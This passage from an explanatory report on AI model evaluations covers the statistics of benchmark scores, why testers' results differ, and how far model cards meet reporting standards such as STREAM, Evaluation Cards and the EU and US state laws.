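$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{k}\right)}$$

The first term, *V*<sub>tasks</sub>, is the variance in the model's success rate from task to task. The second, *V*<sub>runs</sub>, is the average variance between attempts at the same task. They add up to *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.24 in this example.

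For a real model, averaging three runs would give a standard error somewhere between 3.5 and 6 points. It would fall to 3.5 if the model had a 60% chance of solving every task, because all of the variance would be between attempts. It would stay at 6 if the model always solved the same 60% of the tasks and never solved the others, because every run would give the same result.

The table gives both extremes for a pass-or-fail test with a true rate of 60%:

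| Number of tasks | Benchmark of that size | Standard error, no gain from repeats | Standard error, full gain from three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Newer ExploitBench | 11.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 66 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 122 | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 657 | AutomationBench-AA | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | AA-Omniscience | 0.9 | 0.5 |

#### The same model, tested twice

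When two testers run the same model on the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects both scores equally, so only luck in individual attempts can make the scores differ. If each tester does three runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most about 5 points.

The scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for their models do not conflict with those on Snorkel AI's list. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% in OpenAI's launch table and 58.2% on the list. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% in Anthropic's results and 64.8% on the list, a difference of about one task.

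Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so the error is similar. GPT-6 Astra's two scores there, 64.6% and 68.1%, are also compatible. But Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in OpenAI's table and 40.0% on Snorkel AI's list, a difference of nearly nine tasks. If both testers ran each task three times, the gap is more than two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The testers may have used different harnesses, or Fable's safeguards may have blocked some tasks in one of the tests.

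Small differences between testers could also decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic holds the record on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first in its own tests, which is better evidence than either company's table. But its article compares Astra with Fable 5.2 and doesn't mention Mythos 5.2, the model that set Anthropic's record.

#### Two models on the same tasks

Readers need the results for each task, as well as the totals, to judge how convincing a lead is. Suppose one model solves 40 of 66 tasks and another solves 44. If the second solved everything the first did plus four more, the models differ on only four tasks, all in the second's favour. Two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, about one time in eight. If instead the second solved 14 tasks that the first missed, and the first solved 10 that the second missed,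 luck would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

#### Picking the best run

Sampling error normally raises scores as often as it lowers them, but publishing only the best of several runs biases the reported score upward. With a standard error of 3.5 points, the best of five equivalent runs will be about 4 points too high on average. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in The Next Web, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves.

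OpenAI's September table lists each model's best score at any effort setting. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but it favours models that the tester ran at many settings. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was the best of six results, and its score at maximum effort was 98.6%. The difference hardly matters there, but on a small test with scores near 60% it could decide the ranking.

OpenAI also changed some figures after publication. The Next Web, citing Fortune's comparison of archived copies, reports that Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. On 41 problems, these scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model checkpoint, the set-up and the run. That could explain the changes, but people who quoted the table on different days could still disagree about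 how Fable 5.1 compares with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83.0%.

### A checklist for reading a comparison table

- Did every model take the same version of the test and attempt the same tasks? If some are missing, would the ranking survive if the model had failed or passed all of them?
- Which harness, tools and limits did each model have?
- What effort setting produced each score, and does the quoted cost belong to that setting?
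- Does the score include partial credit or an adjustment, and do the other scores in the row as well?
- Which version of the model did the tester run, with which safeguards, and how did refusals and fallback answers count?
- Who ran each test, and has anyone revised the figures since?
- How many tasks does the lead amount to, and is it large compared with the standard error?

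## How complete is the reporting when measured against standards and law?

Readers can use that checklist only if developers publish the details it covers. Researchers have written several standards for what a report should contain, and the EU and three US states now regulate some of that content.

### STREAM: a checklist for chemical and biological tests

STREAM, from 2025, is a standard for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological risk. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups, which Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, summarise:

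- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test concerns, what result would rule that danger in or out, and a sample question with an answer
- **Test construction, grading and scoring:** the number and type of questions, the origin of the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to bring out the model's ability
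- **Model performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline performance:** how people did on the test and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements

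The first version doesn't cover red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people. It therefore largely excludes the exercise with bacteriophage and rare-earth teams that was central to Anthropic's CB-2 decision.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed. For most tests, two people independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then settled the ratings together and invited the companies to object. If a developer withheld something for security reasons, the researchers accepted a third party's confirmation instead.

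The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

Each report had strengths that the others lacked. Google gave confidence intervals for its version of the Virology Capabilities Test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the overall count were each partly met by at least one report, so the companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. The count is probably 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders.

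Copying would not have helped with the other seven. No report gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

Missing details can hide a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed this later recommendation, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might be near its limit.

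Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. Comparing a model with experts is much more useful for judging danger than comparing it with earlier models. However, the virology comparison makes Gemini look better than it should, because the experts took the harder version of the test.

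### Have later cards improved?

Some evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition summarises what companies reported about dangerous capabilities up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute had prepared a similar summary in November 2025. The table compares the two on biology and chemistry:

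| Company | November 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5: biology only | Opus 4.7: adds chemistry and tests by 11 experts |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: question sets, expert comparisons, SecureBio's tests | GPT-5.5: adds biological design tasks and tests by the US government's CAISI |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: question sets and expert assessment | Gemini 3.1 Pro: adds attack scenarios and early results from a laboratory trial |
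| Meta | Llama 4: says it ran tests, but gives no scope or method | Muse Spark: 19 pages on scope, methods and results |
| xAI | Grok 4: benchmarks, no risk level | Grok 4.1: benchmarks, no risk level |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Nothing | Nothing |

Meta's reporting improved most, from saying that it had tested Llama 4 to explaining why Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold before safeguards and how Meta responded.

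The GPT-5.5 card contains some of the details STREAM recommends. It reports 108 short-answer questions with a comparison group of 19 people with doctorates, and a troubleshooting test on which an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Google described the changes it made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. But much of the supporting detail on Gemini 3.1 Pro is in a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro, so readers have to decide how far the older results still apply.

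These summaries can't show how many STREAM criteria each card would meet, because the institute may have left out details that the cards contain. The summaries also predate this autumn's cards.

Developers have made uneven progress in stating what would change their conclusions. OpenAI published indicative marks for GPT-Rosalind-6, so readers can see how close each score came to the High level. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gave no such mark for its biology exercise.

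Anthropic had come closer to a testable statement about AI research with Opus 4.7. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic placed that model below the threshold partly because it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which readers can compare with METR's later estimate of 1.9. The other reason was that the model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. The company's responsible scaling officer made that judgement, and readers have no number to check it against.

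### Grades for nine companies

For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators. One area, risk assessment, has six indicators: tests of dangerous capabilities, disclosure of elicitation methods, trials with people, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in this area, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed.

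The experts found almost no independent review of safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish freely. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said that outside testers finished only after staff had used the model widely for a period. A report that covers risks to the public in detail can therefore include very little about the weeks when only employees had the model.

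The institute also concludes that no company ran a trial with people for the flagship models it examined. This seems to conflict with the laboratory trial listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that trial probably involved an earlier Gemini, since the institute took some of its information from the Gemini 3 Pro report.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports Mistral's objection that the Index doesn't suit its approach of developing models that users can download and modify. The objection may be fair for some indicators, such as monitoring, but it is weaker for risk assessment, because a company that releases a model for download can still publish its tests and can't easily add safeguards once people have copies.

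The grades reflect both the evidence and the experts' own priorities, because the institute sets no fixed weights within an area. One indicator for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could publish excellent test results and still disagree with that policy. The institute also acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. This matters less when judging only the reporting, since the public lacks the information either way.

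### EvalCards: a short form

Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards for readers who want a quick overview. After reviewing 68 papers, they identified three problems with current reporting: others can't reproduce the results, readers can't easily find or understand them, and nobody has a clear way to challenge them. Their preliminary form has fields for the types of input and output tested, the languages tested, capability and safety scores, outside risk assessments, and footnotes.

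They tried to complete the form for three models using public documents:

- For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found scores on 13 benchmarks but could not establish the metric for any of them. They found no safety scores either, although Google's launch post mentioned a safety review.
- Alibaba said it had trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 119 languages, but the benchmarks it cited covered only 63.
- For OLMo 2, an open model, the only safety result was an average of 80.6 across six datasets. A model that scored 95 on five of them and 9 on the sixth would have almost the same average.

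These models are now old, so the examples are better evidence of what the form can reveal than of current practice. The form also has no separate fields for the harness, reasoning effort or number of runs. A developer could put these details in the footnotes, but for an agent test they can matter as much as which benchmark was used.

### Evaluation Cards: a shared database

Despite the similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project that automatically collects results from many sources. Its website is built on Every Eval Ever, a common data format and public collection of test results. Software can convert results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this format. By June 2026 the website covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results.

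The site gives each result a path from a family of benchmarks down to a particular metric. For example, the path for the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH shows that the figure is an accuracy score from Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, one version of the test.

It also shows four signals: whether others have enough information to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with other results. It doesn't grade developers.

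The first signal covers 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of them lack at least one setting that the project considers necessary for repeating the test. For ordinary tests, the required settings are the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the maximum output length. Agent tests also require the harness, a plan and the limits on the run, but no agent result includes the plan or the limits.

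For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outside testers, the outside testers reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers reported none.

A result reported with all the required settings may still be hard to repeat, because those settings don't include reasoning effort, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

The median benchmark has only three of the 28 expected documentation fields filled in (10.7%), but this probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. The figure partly reflects how much the project has collected so far of information that may exist elsewhere. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description from the tool that supplies much of this information, so the median benchmark is probably one without a description. One of the fields relies on developers to report whether a benchmark or model is still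 maintained, and nobody has filled it in.

The lack of independent results is harder to dismiss. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a score. Of the 181 groups of results that allow comparison between organisations, 51.9% contain scores that differ by more than the project's 5% threshold.

Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error. The site can show readers where set-ups may have differed, but they need the settings to check whether they did.

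### What the law requires

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Index suggests the companies' voluntary safety system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative. Existing laws deal with two separate matters: how well a developer tests its model and how much it tells others.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. The Future of Life Institute summarises the Code's Measure 3.2 as requiring evaluations that are at least state of the art, include open-ended testing, and are valid and reproducible. A valid test measures what it is meant to measure, and its result holds outside the test.

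Signatories submit a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may know more about a model than the public does when the model card gives little detail.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 concern what developers publish. By the institute's summary, all three require a large frontier developer to issue a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to summarise:

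- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps the developer took to follow its framework

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require independent audits, annually from 2028.

| Rule | Duty | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluate to a set standard and write a Model Report | The AI Office; the public share is unconfirmed |
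| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Summarise risk assessments in a transparency report | The public |
| SB 315, from 2028 | Undergo an annual independent audit | Unconfirmed |

It is also unconfirmed what the three states' regulators can demand beyond the published summaries.

The state laws address one complaint from 2025, that some safety reports appeared months after the model or not at all. They do much less to help readers check a score, because none of the four required summaries has to include a sample question, the prompts or the number of runs. A developer could therefore comply and still miss most of the STREAM criteria. This autumn's OpenAI and Anthropic cards already go well beyond a summary.

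The laws' requirements also depend on each developer's own framework. If a company's framework doesn't cover automated AI research, for example, the duty to summarise assessments under that framework doesn't force it to test for that risk. The Index's experts found no data on AI research in xAI's assessment, and a rule of this kind would require that data only if xAI had committed to the test.

Regulators will also have to decide what counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation six days after the main card. If that version is a substantial modification, OpenAI must publish a new set of summaries. Otherwise, readers may have to rely on results for a different version.

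China has no binding national rule on assessing frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai would call for an evaluation report with detailed methods, quantitative data and an analysis of wrong classifications. This is more specific about methods than the American summaries. But the draft has no legal force, and it would require tests of dangerous capabilities only for cyberattacks.

### Why developers withhold details

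Some details could help an attacker. For example, a sample question about a biological weapon might name a dangerous organism or describe a useful step. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive parts, as OpenAI did when it published research on biological threats in 2024. Even a redacted question can show whether a test requires a fact or a plan. A redacted sample would have helped readers understand the private set of 33 questions about biological weapons used to test Claude 4, because they couldn't tell which kind of knowledge it tested.

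Publishing a single question exposes very little of a test, though developers may also worry about contamination. They could remove the question from the test before publishing it, so that no future score depends on it.

Elicitation methods are harder to disclose because they may help attackers get more out of a model and may be commercially valuable. Anthropic gave the commercial reason for its redactions in METR's November report.

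For such cases, Reed and colleagues propose that the developer publish what it can and give the full details to an independent third party, which would then state publicly whether the elicitation followed best practice. A confidential annex for a regulator could work similarly. Either arrangement would help readers judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, but they still couldn't compare two companies' scores without knowing how the prompts and tools differed.

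A number alone reveals little, so secrecy is a poor reason for not reporting what result would have changed a decision. A stronger objection is that developers weigh many kinds of evidence and may not know in advance how they will combine it. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, which they could revise later. Readers would then see any change in the standard and could ask why it was made.

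An outside auditor could check both the confidential details and how the developer applies its own thresholds. Illinois's audits may provide this check from 2028, although the Index's experts warn that such rules will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously. The auditor must also be independent enough to report bad news. If the developer pays for the audit and can block its publication, readers will get little more assurance than from the model card.
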